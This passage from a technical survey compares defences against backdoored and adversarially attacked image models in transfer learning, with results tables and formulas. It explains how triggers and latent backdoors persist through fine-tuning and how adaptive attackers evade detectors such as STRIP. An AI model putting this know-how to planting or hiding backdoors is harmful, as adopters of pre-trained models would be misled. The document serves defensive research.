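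They tried this on three backdoor attacks, each against two kinds of network. Without the defence, the attacks succeeded between 95.6% and 100% of the time, and with it between 1.5% and 4.8%. Clean accuracy fell by 2.5 to 4.3 percentage points. Simply flipping each image left to right lowered clean accuracy by less than one point and stopped two of the attacks, but the third still succeeded more than 95% of the time. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021) explains that the third attack's trigger is symmetric, so it looks the same after a flip.

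These results are much better than those of input dropout against evasion, but they depend on an attacker who pastes the same trigger digitally into the same corner every time. A sticker on a real road sign appears at a different size and position in each photograph, so a backdoor that works on the road must already tolerate the kind of changes ShrinkPad introduces. Li and colleagues make this connection, and report that an attacker who allows for such transformations can evade their defence. (Backdoors designed to survive input pre-processing come up again under removal methods.) ShrinkPad is therefore probably worth using, despite its small drawbacks, where images arrive as files, but it is much less reliable in a dashboard camera.

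A more elaborate approach damages the image and then restores it with a diffusion model, a generator that has learned to turn noisy pictures into clean ones. ZIP damages the image with simple transformations, while SampDetox adds noise. The restored picture is meant to show the same road sign without the trigger. When Huang and colleagues tested both methods in their 2026 study of BackdoorIDS, attack success rates ranged from 16% to 82% with ZIP and from 11% to 47% with SampDetox.

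Input dropout, ShrinkPad and the restoration methods all return a label for every image, and that label is meant to be correct. A low attack success rate does not show that it is, because the rate counts only images that the model puts in the attacker's chosen class. If the attacker wanted a stop sign classified as "speed limit" and the model classified it as "no entry", the defence would count as successful.

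### Rejecting images that behave oddly

Other methods use random changes to detect suspicious images. The program alters the image, checks how the model's output changes, and refuses to classify the image if the result is suspicious. A person or another system must then handle the rejected image, but the trigger's robustness now makes it easier to detect.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, blend each incoming image with many clean ones, 100 in their main tests. If the image is an ordinary handwritten 8, a blend with a 5 or a 3 confuses the model. If it carries a trigger, the model goes on confidently predicting the attacker's class whatever is mixed in. The program measures this with entropy, which is 0 when the model is certain and reaches about 3.3 when it considers ten classes equally likely. With $y_{n,i}$ as the probability that the model gives to class $i$ for the $n$-th blend,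 the score is

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_i y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}.$$

The defence rejects inputs that score below a threshold, which the adopter sets using only clean images. For small colour pictures in ten classes, clean images scored 0.97 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.30. A threshold of 0.28 rejected about 1% of them.

At that 1% setting, STRIP missed none of the triggered images in the tests on colour pictures and traffic signs, each using 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images. It missed 1.85% of handwritten digits with a small square trigger. The STRIP paper states that a 1% rejection rate always kept misses below 1%. The digit result contradicts this, though the average over all the paper's tests was lower.

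STRIP also caught a trigger that would defeat pixel dropping, a faint Hello Kitty picture spread over the whole image. The margin was thin, as the lowest score among clean images was 0.0035 and the highest among triggered ones was 0.0024. Speed is less of a concern, because ten blends were enough for traffic signs, and checking an image took about 6 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for classifying it.

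The method depends on a trigger that works on any image. The STRIP researchers built a backdoor that worked on seven of ten classes, with a 98.2% success rate on those classes, and found that STRIP could not reliably detect it without examples of triggered images to learn from. This gap is serious for road signs, because an attacker may care only about stop signs. An adaptive attacker can also train the model so that clean and triggered images get similar scores. When the researchers tried this, the backdoor still worked 99.95% of the time, but all clean images scored above 3.0, which would alert an adopter who checked the scores. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports an attack that matches the two sets of scores so closely that no threshold separates them.

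In *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022) used an alternative to blending for vision transformers. These networks cut an image into square patches and process them as a sequence. The researchers either drop random patches or shuffle them, and count how often the predicted label changes over repeated trials.

Dropping and shuffling image patches catch different triggers. On two of three datasets, a transformer kept almost all of its clean accuracy with nearly half of the image missing, while a backdoor with a small, local trigger quickly failed. An image whose label keeps changing as patches are dropped is therefore suspicious. Dropping patches has much less effect on a trigger that covers the whole image. Shuffling them disrupts the model's predictions on clean images but leaves most whole-image triggers working, so an image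 that keeps its label after shuffling is suspicious.

Doan and colleagues found no such clear gap in convolutional networks, the older design behind VGG-Face and InceptionV3. These networks lost more clean accuracy when patches were missing, and their backdoors survived better. The experiments also started from clean teachers and placed the backdoor in the student's training data, whereas someone adopting a downloaded model worries that the teacher itself has a backdoor.

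### BackdoorIDS and the cost of false alarms

Huang and colleagues' own method, BackdoorIDS, assumes the adopter has only a suspect encoder and one image. It divides the image into 256 blocks and masks them one after another in random order until three quarters are masked, recording the encoder's features after each step.

A clean image's features drift gradually as more of the picture disappears. A triggered image's features barely change at first, because the trigger dominates them, and then make the sudden jump that the method looks for. To detect the jump, the program measures the average distance $\tilde P$ between the features of the first five images in the sequence. These are a safe baseline, because a trigger in a single block has only a 2% chance of disappearing that early. It then groups the whole sequence with a clustering method that joins points closer together than

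$$r = s\,\tilde P,$$

where $s$ is a setting that the adopter chooses. If everything falls into one group, the image passes. More than one group means rejection.

Huang and colleagues tested this on encoders with four kinds of backdoor, with triggers in 5% of the test images. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, then clean accuracy, in per cent.

| Backdoor | No defence | ZIP | SampDetox | BackdoorIDS |
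|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 99.5 / 79.1 | 15.9 / 62.2 | 11.4 / 63.5 | 4.5 / 65.7 |
| Drupe | 83.1 / 75.0 | 21.2 / 62.0 | 14.4 / 60.9 | 7.6 / 56.0 |
| BadCLIP, convolutional encoder | 99.6 / 57.5 | 48.3 / 45.2 | 32.2 / 49.0 | 6.9 / 42.5 |
| BadCLIP, transformer encoder | 100.0 / 61.4 | 54.7 / 47.5 | 46.6 / 49.3 | 4.1 / 46.9 |

The fourth backdoor, BadVision, has a trigger spread over the whole image and attacks a model that writes captions. BackdoorIDS detected 97% of its triggered images. Patch dropping and shuffling detected 41%. DeDe, which tries to reconstruct the image from its features and rejects it if the reconstruction is poor, detected 7%.

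Patch processing caught 83% of triggered images on BadCLIP's transformer encoder and 63% on the convolutional one, which agrees with the 2022 findings. But it also caught 84% on BadEncoder, which used a convolutional network, so the type of network does not fully explain the differences in detection rate.

BackdoorIDS stops far more attacks than the restoration methods, but the clean accuracy figures need some care, because Huang and colleagues count every rejected clean image as a mistake. By that measure, it costs 13 to 19 points. The restoration methods cost 8 to 17, so the difference is smaller than one might expect. The kinds of mistake differ too, since a rejection at least tells the adopter that something needs checking, whereas a restored image with the wrong label looks like any other result. (The numbers for Drupe do not quite fit together. The counts that Huang and colleagues give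 imply that about 64% of clean images passed with the right label, rather than 56%.)

False alarms are the main obstacle. With its default settings, BackdoorIDS rejected between 17% and 28% of clean images. If 50 of 1,000 images from the BadEncoder test contained triggers, it would catch about 48 of them but also reject 165 of the 950 clean images, so more than three in four rejections would be mistakes. Even with no attack, a dashboard camera with the same error rate would reject about one sign in six. That rules it out for driving, but it might be workable at a security desk with few visitors, where a guard can check the rejected faces.

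Huang and colleagues report that computing the baseline from more images brings the false alarm rate close to zero, and that the method still catches more triggers than the older methods did. An adopter should tune the settings on its own clean images before judging the method. With a CLIP transformer encoder, detection failed once heavy JPEG compression lowered the image quality score below 40. The check took about 0.03 seconds per image on small encoders and 0.2 seconds on CLIP.

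All four backdoors were older than BackdoorIDS, so these tests do not include an attacker who adapts to evade it. STRIP's history suggests that someone will try. Some of the misses are harmless, since only 49% of the Drupe images that BackdoorIDS missed activated the backdoor, compared with 90% of those it caught.

### What a smoothing certificate guarantees

Randomised smoothing is meant to avoid this contest by proving a limit on what any attacker can do. In its original form, as a defence against evasion attacks, the program adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common label. If that label wins by a wide margin, a theorem guarantees that no change to the image below a certain size, called the certified radius, could alter the result. This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence, whereas input dropout's three votes provide no such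 guarantee.

Backdoors are harder because the attacker has usually altered the training data as well as the image. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, treat training and classification as one long calculation $f(X, y, x)$, which takes the training images $X$, their labels $y$ and the new image $x$, and returns a label. They add noise to all three, repeat the entire calculation, and take the majority. The certificate covers any attack with

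$$\|\delta_1\|_0 + \|\delta_2\|_0 + \|\delta_3\|_0 \le R,$$

where the three terms count the training pixels, training labels and test pixels that the attacker has changed.

Wang, Cao and colleagues trained 10,000 small networks to tell handwritten ones from sevens, using 100 training images. For 36% of test images, they could guarantee the correct answer if the attacker changed no more than two pixels or labels in total. Poisoning one training image with a one-pixel trigger and a false label would take both changes, leaving none for adding the trigger to the test image. They call the method's effectiveness limited.

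Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, measure a trigger by its overall strength instead of counting pixels. They train hundreds of models on noisy copies of the data, and guarantee that the majority label is the same as it would have been without the trigger in the training images, provided that

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{r}\|\delta_i\|_2^2} < R.$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the trigger the attacker added to the $i$-th of $r$ poisoned images. The total grows with the number of poisoned images, so 100 copies of a trigger of strength 0.1 give a total of 1.

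Weber and colleagues tested triggers of strength 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, that is equivalent to changing a single pixel by a tenth of its range. A white 3-by-3 square on a black background has a strength of 3, and a sticker on a road sign is stronger still. On images where the backdoor had fooled an ordinary model, they certified the correct label for 23% to 25% of handwritten digits and small colour pictures, and for 9% to 16% of larger photographs. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than 4 points, but the adopter has to train and run 200 to 1,000 models.

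Neither experiment covers a teacher that somebody has altered directly. Weber and colleagues started from pre-trained weights, but they assumed that the attacker could change only the fine-tuning data. All of their noisy models begin from the same teacher. If that teacher already contains a backdoor, a student trained on poisoned data and one trained on clean data may both inherit it. Both could then classify the stickered stop sign as a speed limit, and the certificate would still be valid because it only requires the two students to agree.

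The original form of smoothing, which adds noise only to the test image, applies here. Its guarantee does not depend on how the model got its weights, so it holds for a student with a backdoored teacher. If the trigger is smaller than the certified radius, adding it to an image cannot change the label. The guarantee gives no protection against a visible sticker, and it can mislead. If the backdoor works reliably through the noise, nearly every noisy copy of the image gets the attacker's label, so the wrong label receives a large certified radius.

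## Moving a student's weights away from its teacher's

An adopter can also modify the student model instead of randomising its input images. Evasion through a public teacher works because the student represents images in nearly the same way as the teacher. If the adopter retrains the student until its internal representations differ from the teacher's, while keeping its answers correct, an attack prepared on the teacher should no longer work on the student.

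Removing a backdoor is a different aim from moving the student's weights away from the teacher's. It means stopping the student from responding to a trigger, even if the student still closely resembles the teacher in other ways. The same retraining might achieve both aims, but success at one is not evidence of success at the other.

### The neuron-distance method

Wang and colleagues start with a student that the adopter has already trained in the usual way, with its first K layers frozen. They unfreeze all the layers and train the student again on the same images, with an extra condition:

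$$\min\ \mathrm{CrossEntropy}(Y_{\text{true}}, Y_{\text{pred}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{x \in X_{\text{train}}} \big\|\, |W_s| \circ (T_K(x) - S_K(x)) \,\big\|_2 > D_{th}$$

Cross-entropy is the ordinary training loss, which falls as the student's predictions $Y_{\text{pred}}$ approach the correct labels $Y_{\text{true}}$. $T_K(x)$ and $S_K(x)$ are the teacher's and student's representations of image $x$ at layer K, each with one number per neuron. The program subtracts one from the other, multiplies each neuron's difference by that neuron's weight in $|W_s|$ ($\circ$ means item-by-item multiplication), and takes the length of the resulting vector. The sum of these lengths over all the training images $X_{\text{train}}$ has to exceed the threshold $D_{th}$. This sum starts at zero because the frozen layers are exact copies of the teacher's.

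A neuron's weight in $|W_s|$ is the sum of the absolute values of its connections to the next layer. Without these weights, the student could meet the condition by changing neurons that barely affect the next layer. For example, a neuron that differs from the teacher's by 10 but has connections totalling 0.1 adds only 1 to its image's list, whereas one that differs by 2 and has connections totalling 10 adds 20. Wang and colleagues omit the weights for layers whose outputs all count equally, such as convolutional ones.

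The program adds a penalty to the loss whenever the distance is below the threshold. A higher threshold gives more protection but can reduce accuracy, so Wang and colleagues suggest raising it in steps while accuracy remains acceptable. An adopter cannot copy the threshold from another project, because the total distance depends on the number of training images and the size of the layer. The researchers tried thresholds up to 30,000 for faces and 10,000 for irises.

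### What it achieved in 2018

| Student | Clean accuracy | Targeted success | Non-targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, before | 98.55% | 92.6% | 100% |
| Faces, after | 95.69% | 30.87% | 91.45% |
| Irises, before | 88.27% | 100% | 100% |
| Irises, after | 91.0% | 12.6% | 94.83% |

Wang and colleagues report 95.9% elsewhere for the targeted attack on the undefended iris student and do not explain the difference. The traffic-sign student behaved much like the face student.

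On faces, input dropout had cut targeted success to almost the same level, 30.3%, but it lowered clean accuracy by about 7 points, compared with about 3 for neuron distance. The difference was greater on irises, where dropout severely reduced the student's accuracy and neuron distance increased it. Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to retraining having found a better solution than the original training.

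As with dropout, non-targeted attacks still succeed almost as often as before. Most attacked faces still get the wrong name, though usually not the one the attacker wanted, so neuron distance would help the camera firm little more than dropout would.

Retraining the face student took two hours instead of several minutes. The extra time is minor for a single model, but the need for training data may be a bigger limitation. The face student had 90 training images per person, and unfreezing layers can ruin accuracy when an adopter has fewer. Wang and colleagues do not report how neuron distance performs with fewer images.

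The fingerprint test for identifying a teacher also failed on the retrained students. With the true teacher as the candidate, the Gini coefficient averaged more than 0.9846 for both faces and irises, whereas a value below 0.1 would have identified the teacher. This hinders attackers, but it also hinders customers who want to know whether a product contains a compromised teacher. Anyone who uses the method therefore has more reason to keep a written record of the teacher.

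### Whether an attacker can get round it

Wang and colleagues claim that the method has no clear countermeasure, because attackers lack the student's training data and cannot reproduce the retrained student. This is reasonable for a targeted attack on a private face recogniser, but weaker for road signs, which anyone can photograph. An attacker could build a similar student from the same teacher, retrain it in the same way and prepare the attack on that. This might fail, since a student can move away from its teacher in many directions, but the 2018 study did not try it. An attacker who only wants a wrong answer needs no countermeasure, because the original attack still works more than nine times in ten. Moving the student away from its teacher also gives no protection if the attacker extracts the student's weights from a camera.

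The distance is also an imperfect measure of safety. If somebody reordered the neurons in layer K of a student with frozen layers and rewired the next layer to match, the student would classify every image exactly as before, including every attacked one. But the measured distance could be large, because the formula compares each neuron with the teacher's neuron in the same position. Ordinary retraining is unlikely to produce such a reordering, and the drop in targeted success shows that it did not in these experiments. An adopter still has to measure attack success directly, because reaching the distance threshold does not prove that the student resists the attack.

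*Renofeation* (Chin, Zhang and Marculescu, 2020) gives some support to the idea behind the method. Rezaei and Liu had designed an attack that needs only the public teacher, for students with only a new last layer. Chin, Zhang and Marculescu tried it on students whose adopters had trained every layer. It made these students misclassify between 14% and 89% of the images they had originally classified correctly, depending on the task. Across five training methods and five datasets, the attack tended to succeed less often as the student's weights or features moved further from the teacher's. The attack could change each pixel by up to 40% of its range, which people might well notice, so these rates are not comparable with those from 2018.

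The evidence from 2025 is more mixed. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) compared 20 public image networks using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two networks respond to the same images. CKA compares which images each network treats as alike, so reordering the neurons does not affect it. Klause and Bunzel then prepared attacks on each network and tried them on the others. Similarity correlated with attack success in some groups of networks, but not in ResNet and RegNet models, two common families.

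A simple prediction program did better on some attacks. It used the similarity scores and the number of layers to predict how often an attack would succeed. For attacks that only query a network, its predictions were within one percentage point in 74% of non-targeted cases and 96% of targeted ones. For attacks that use a network's weights, its predictions were that close in about 3% of cases and were worse than guessing the average, although it predicted one such attack, Carlini-Wagner, well. This is unhelpful for an adopter because an attacker can read a public teacher's weights.

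Klause and Bunzel compared different designs rather than students with their teachers, so their result does not refute the neuron-distance method. Their similarity scores all lay between 0.32 and 0.57, so the study cannot show what happens when a student that starts as a near-copy of its teacher moves away from it. They also report that targeted attacks generally transferred better than non-targeted ones. This is the reverse of the usual pattern and a reason to treat their success rates with some caution.

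In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (2025) propose testing a model with attacks prepared on at least one similar network and one dissimilar one. As starting points, they suggest a CKA score of about 0.55 or above for the similar network and about 0.35 or below for the dissimilar one. They present no new measurements and rely on the 2025 similarity results more confidently than those results justify. But their advice is sensible here, because a student that has moved away from RoadBase may have moved closer to another public model. The camera firm should test its student with attacks prepared on both.

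### Starting from fresh weights

Chin and colleagues' defence, Renofeation, starts the student with random weights instead of copying the teacher's. The student then learns from the adopter's images both to give the correct labels and to produce features similar to the teacher's. Matching the teacher's features lets the student benefit from what the teacher learned on a much larger dataset.

A student that imitated the features too closely would become vulnerable again, so Renofeation makes the imitation imprecise. During training, it randomly hides 10% of the features (ordinary dropout, not input dropout). It also averages the weights from many points late in training.

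Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate, then clean accuracy, in per cent. Any wrong label counts as a successful attack. All the students use ResNet-18, a small convolutional network.

| Training | Dogs | Birds | Human actions | Indoor scenes | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New last layer only | 96.1 / 84.2 | 96.5 / 67.0 | 92.5 / 73.6 | 89.0 / 72.5 | 86.4 / 88.5 |
| All layers fine-tuned | 89.4 / 81.8 | 50.3 / 77.7 | 73.8 / 77.2 | 54.8 / 75.4 | 14.1 / 95.7 |
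| Random weights, no teacher | 6.0 / 70.8 | 6.1 / 69.8 | 5.8 / 51.9 | 6.7 / 59.9 | 3.0 / 87.4 |
| Renofeation | 9.8 / 78.1 | 3.4 / 79.0 | 7.2 / 79.1 | 11.1 / 76.8 | 2.9 / 95.6 |

A student trained with Renofeation is nearly as hard to fool as one trained without a teacher, and usually about as accurate as a fine-tuned one. Renofeation therefore protects against an attacker who will accept any wrong label, which neuron distance did not, although the two defences were tested against different attacks. The student is less accurate than a fine-tuned one on dog pictures, because the teacher was trained on those same pictures and copying its weights helped more than usual.

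Starting the student from random weights and making its imitation of the teacher imprecise both weaken the attack. On human actions, the attack succeeded 93.5% of the time against a student that began with the teacher's weights and imitated its features. Starting from random weights cut this to 60.8%, and the two sources of imprecision cut it to 7.2%.

These tests also show that a student's distance from its teacher is an imperfect guide to how well it resists the attack. On indoor scenes, a student trained with weight averaging alone stayed closer to the teacher's features than one trained with dropout alone (0.82 against 0.89 on the researchers' measure). Yet the attack fooled the weight-averaged student less often, 16.7% of the time against 22.3%.

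Renofeation takes 90,000 training steps, compared with 30,000 for fine-tuning, but works fairly well with small datasets. With about 10 training pictures per bird species, it reached 61.8% accuracy, compared with 26.1% for a student trained without a teacher, and the attack succeeded 5.6% of the time.

### Reusing only the relevant weights

A general-purpose teacher contains much that a particular student does not need. *Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering* (2023) blames inherited weaknesses mainly on adopters copying all the weights indiscriminately, and proposes removing the irrelevant ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReMoS*, had already developed a method on the same principle:

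1. Run the student's training images through the teacher and count how often each neuron is active. A weight's use is the sum of the counts for the two neurons it connects.
2. Rank all the weights by use and again by size, from lowest to highest, and subtract the size rank from the use rank.
3. Keep the weights with high scores and set the rest to zero.
4. Fine-tune the whole student as usual.

Among 1,000 weights, one that ranks 900th for use and 200th for size scores 700, so the student keeps it. One that ranks 300th for use and 950th for size scores −650 and is reset to zero. The method favours small weights because large ones carry more of the teacher's knowledge, and Zhang and colleagues want the student to inherit as little of that as the task allows.

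Against the attack that Chin and colleagues used, ReMoS reduced the success rate by 75% on ResNet-18 and 78% on the larger ResNet-50 compared with ordinary fine-tuning, with an accuracy loss of less than 2%. It kept most of the teacher's weights, which suggests that an adopter needs to move only the right weights away from the teacher's. Choosing the weights takes a few minutes, and training takes about as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

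Zhang and colleagues found Renofeation less accurate than fine-tuning, but they gave every method 30,000 training steps, a third as many as Chin and colleagues used. They also found Renofeation less accurate on ResNet-50 than on ResNet-18, whereas Chin and colleagues found the opposite on all five datasets. Too little training probably explains these results, so the comparison doesn't show that ReMoS is better for an adopter who can train for longer.

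### What happens to a planted trigger

None of these studies tested neuron distance against a backdoored teacher. The 2018 tests covered only evasion, and neither Chin and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues included neuron distance in their comparisons.

There is reason to doubt that it would remove a backdoor, because the distance in the formula covers only the adopter's training images, which normally contain no triggers. Suppose layer K of RoadBase has three neurons, each with a weight of 1, and the third responds only to the attacker's sticker.

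| | Clean stop sign | Stop sign with sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 4, 1, 0 | 4, 1, 9 |
| Retrained student | 1, 5, 0 | 1, 5, 9 |

On the clean sign, the student is at a distance of $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$ from the teacher, which would satisfy a threshold of 4 for this image. But the third neuron responds to the sticker as before. If a 9 there still leads the next layer to output "speed limit", the backdoor works.

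Ordinary training tends not to change that neuron. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero unless their input is positive. If such a neuron outputs zero for every training image, small changes to the weights leading into or out of it do not affect the loss, so training does not change them (apart from any shrinking applied to all weights). Changes in earlier layers may still disrupt the trigger response by accident, but the method does not ensure this.

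ReMoS is better suited to this problem because it gives a low usage score to weights around neurons that clean images never activate. Zhang and colleagues tested it on ResNet-50 teachers with a backdoor designed to survive transfer, using triggers such as a Firefox logo. After ordinary fine-tuning, students misclassified 72.91% of triggered images. ReMoS cut this by 86%, to roughly 10%, about the same as for students trained from scratch. Students trained from scratch inherit nothing from the teacher, so much of the remaining 10% may be ordinary mistakes.

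ReMoS did less well on text classifiers. It reduced two kinds of backdoor by an average of 50% and 61% across several models and datasets, but in the worst of 16 cases the backdoor still caused errors 85.91% of the time. Zhang and colleagues did not test ReMoS against an adaptive attacker, who might make it keep the backdoor by training the backdoor to rely on small weights or on neurons that the student's own images use.

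Chin and colleagues tested Renofeation only against evasion. Zhang and colleagues included it in their image experiments but did not discuss its backdoor result separately. Renofeation should help against backdoors, because the student starts with fresh weights, inheriting none of those that produce the trigger response, and imitates the teacher only on images without the trigger. An adopter could check any of the three methods by applying it to a test teacher with a known backdoor and measuring how often the trigger still works in the student.

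## Changing the weights to remove a backdoor

Other methods change the weights specifically to remove a backdoor. The adopter usually has to do this without knowing the trigger, which weights respond to it, or whether there is a backdoor.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning often leaves a backdoor in place

Many adopters already fine-tune on clean images, so this is the obvious first way to try to remove a backdoor. However, fine-tuning has little effect on weights that clean images never use, such as those of the neuron in the earlier example that responds only to a sticker, because those weights do not affect the loss.

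Many training programs also shrink every weight slightly at each step, a technique called weight decay. In theory, this would eventually erase weights that clean images never use, but it is very slow. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay setting of 0.0005, each step multiplies an unused weight by 0.999995. After 10,000 steps, the weight is still about 95% of its original size.

Fine-tuning is more likely to remove a backdoor that shares neurons with ordinary images, because training on clean images changes those neurons' weights and may overwrite the trigger response. But any such removal is accidental, because the loss doesn't measure how the student responds to triggers. Once the student classifies clean images correctly, the loss no longer pushes the weights to change. Results therefore vary a lot, and in the ReMoS experiments most triggered images still fooled the fine-tuned students.

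With latent backdoors, the choice of layers determines the outcome. In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) describe a backdoor aimed at a class that the teacher does not yet contain. Testing the teacher cannot reveal the backdoor because the teacher cannot predict that class. The backdoor starts to work when an adopter builds a student that includes the class, for example by adding a particular politician to a face recogniser.

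This kind of backdoor depends on layers that the adopter freezes. Of the four defences Yao and colleagues tried, only training several layers disrupted the backdoor, though this may reduce accuracy on clean inputs. *Poison-then-Hide* cites a fall in the attack's success rate from 99% to 0% when the adopter trains every layer.

Developers often recommend which layers to freeze, and a dishonest developer can expect most adopters to follow this advice. An adopter who doubts a developer should therefore ignore it and train more of the network, if there is enough data to do so without ruining clean accuracy.

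### Fine-pruning

Fine-pruning deals with the neurons that fine-tuning cannot reach. Two of the BadNets researchers, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, proposed it with Kang Liu in 2018. It has three steps:

1. Run $n$ clean images through the model and compute each neuron's average output, $\bar a_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_j(x_i)$.
2. Remove neurons in order, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy falls to the lowest level the adopter will accept.
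3. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean images to recover the lost accuracy.

The pruning step uses only this ranking, with no other objective, and the last step minimises the ordinary training loss. The adopter needs some clean, labelled images, but not the whole original training set.

Pruning and fine-tuning compensate for each other's weaknesses. Pruning removes trigger neurons that are inactive on clean images, while fine-tuning may alter those that are also active on clean images. A trigger can still work after both if it relies on neurons that are active on clean images, because pruning keeps them and fine-tuning may not change their response to the trigger.

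*Poison-then-Hide* tests fine-pruning on a classifier of aerial photographs with a backdoor designed to survive fine-tuning. Pruning the finished classifier cut the attack's success rate from 87% to 20%, but it also cut clean accuracy from 93% to 62%. Further fine-tuning on clean images raised accuracy to 92% but also raised the attack's success rate to 48%. Nobody would use the classifier at 62% accuracy, so an adopter who measured the attack only after pruning would underestimate its success rate in the classifier they ended up using.

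### Distillation from a cleaner model

In distillation, one model learns to imitate another, the guide. If the guide is cleaner, the backdoor may weaken.

Neural attention distillation (NAD), from 2021, makes its own guide:

1. Copy the suspect model and fine-tune the copy on clean images. This copy is the guide.
2. For each image, compute an attention map at several layers of both models. The map shows which parts of the image produce the strongest response.
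3. Train the suspect model to give correct labels and to match the guide's maps.

If $F_{l,c}$ is the output of channel $c$ at layer $l$, one way to compute the map is $A_l = \sum_c |F_{l,c}|^2$. The training loss is then

$$\mathrm{CrossEntropy} + \beta \sum_l \left\| \frac{A_l}{\|A_l\|} - \frac{A_l^{\text{guide}}}{\|A_l^{\text{guide}}\|} \right\|_2,$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the maps matter. NAD's designers used clean images amounting to 5% of the training set, and reported that this was enough to erase the backdoors they tried without an obvious loss of accuracy.

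NAD's guide is a fine-tuned copy of the suspect model, so it can keep any trigger response that fine-tuning does not disturb. NAD also compares the two models' attention maps only on clean images. It should therefore work best on backdoors that fine-tuning has already weakened.

MIMIC applies distillation to encoders. It guides the imitation using mutual information, a measure of how much can be learned about one set of numbers from another. *Poison-then-Hide* tested a version that used a separate reference encoder as the guide. MIMIC cut the attack's success rate to below 4% in every case. Further fine-tuning on clean images then raised the rate to between 7% and 20% when the reference was truly clean, and to between 25% and 47% when the reference was a pruned copy of the suspect encoder.

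The quality of the reference matters, but an adopter with an encoder known to be clean could often build on that instead. MIMIC makes most sense when the suspect encoder is much better for the task than any trusted one.

### Attacking the model in order to repair it

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), also from 2021, looks for fragile neurons rather than idle ones. It relies on an observation that small changes to a backdoored model's neurons can make it output the attacker's class even without a trigger. The program gives every neuron a mask value $m_j$ between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept), then searches for masks that keep the model accurate while an imaginary attacker disturbs the neurons:

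$$\min_{0 \le m_j \le 1}\ \Big[\alpha\,L(m \circ w) + (1-\alpha) \max_{|\delta_j| \le \varepsilon} L\big((m+\delta) \circ w\big)\Big]$$

Here $w$ stands for the neurons' weights, $L$ is the loss on clean images, $\delta$ is the disturbance and $\varepsilon$ limits its size. The full version also disturbs the constants added at each neuron. $\alpha$ balances ordinary accuracy against accuracy under attack. The program then removes every neuron whose mask value falls below a threshold. In its designers' tests, ANP gave good results with clean images amounting to only 1% of the training set. The method fails if the backdoor relies on neurons that are no more fragile than the others.

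I-BAU, from 2022, disturbs the images instead of the neurons:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\| \le C}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big)$$

The inner step finds one pattern $\delta$ that causes as many mistakes as possible when added to all $n$ clean images, much as a trigger would. The outer step changes the model's weights $\theta$ so that the model gives the correct labels $y_i$ despite the pattern. The program repeats both steps, taking into account how changing the weights would change the worst pattern. The adopter needs clean, labelled images and must choose a limit $C$ on the pattern's size. A visible sticker may exceed this limit, so the training may never cover anything like it.

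I-BAU resembles trigger inversion, but it doesn't require knowing whether the pattern it finds is the attacker's. Any pattern that makes the model fail is worth training against, though each one also leaves the model with less capacity for ordinary images.

### When the encoder, the data or both are poisoned

All the methods above need images that the adopter knows are clean, but an adopter may have collected its training images from the same untrustworthy sources as the encoder. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Transfer Learning*, tested 14 older defences in this situation. An attacker could poison the encoder, the adopter's dataset, or both with the same trigger. The adopter could train only a three-layer classifier on top of a frozen encoder.

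The table shows some of the results. The poisoned datasets usually contained triggers in 20% of the images labelled with the attacker's chosen class. Each cell in the last two columns gives the percentage before and after the defence.

| Defence | Poisoned part | Task | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Data | Everyday objects | 85.0 → 82.9 | 92.2 → 76.0 |
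| Confusion training | Data | Everyday objects | 85.0 → 85.0 | 92.2 → 92.2 |
| ABL | Data | Traffic signs | 77.5 → 46.7 | 91.1 → 64.9 |
| ABL | Both | Traffic signs | 74.4 → 20.4 | 98.6 → 96.2 |
| CBD | Data | Traffic signs | 79.2 → 61.5 | 96.4 → 77.5 |
| CBD | Both | Traffic signs | 74.7 → 38.8 | 99.3 → 92.8 |
| I-BAU | Data | Traffic signs | 81.8 → 16.6 | 95.0 → 21.2 |
| SSL-Distillation | Encoder | House numbers | 73.0 → 72.8 | 92.7 → 50.1 |

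Activation clustering and confusion training are meant to identify the poisoned images so that the adopter can delete them. Clustering, which looks for images with unusual features, found 72% of the poisoned images, but the rest were enough to keep the backdoor working. Confusion training teaches the model wrong labels for some clean images, so that it forgets ordinary features and still predicts only the poisoned images well. It found no poisoned images here, even with 1,000 clean images.

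These two methods fail largely because the encoder is frozen. When Zhang and colleagues trained the whole network on poisoned data, its features clearly separated clean images from poisoned ones, but this separation blurred or disappeared when they trained only the last layers.

ABL and CBD rely on a model learning a backdoor faster than the real task. ABL makes the model unlearn the images it learned fastest, while CBD trains a second model to differ from one that has learned mostly the backdoor. With a pre-trained encoder, however, the model also learns ordinary images quickly, and for one attack it learned them faster than the poisoned ones. The ABL figures in the table come from its mildest setting, which unlearned 1% of the images. Harsher settings removed some backdoors, but only when clean accuracy had dropped below 20%.

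The CLP method, which needs no clean images, removes channels whose weights allow an unusually large response to a small change in their input. The researchers tried it with about 100 settings on a poisoned encoder, a poisoned dataset and both together. No setting gave high clean accuracy and a low attack success rate at the same time.

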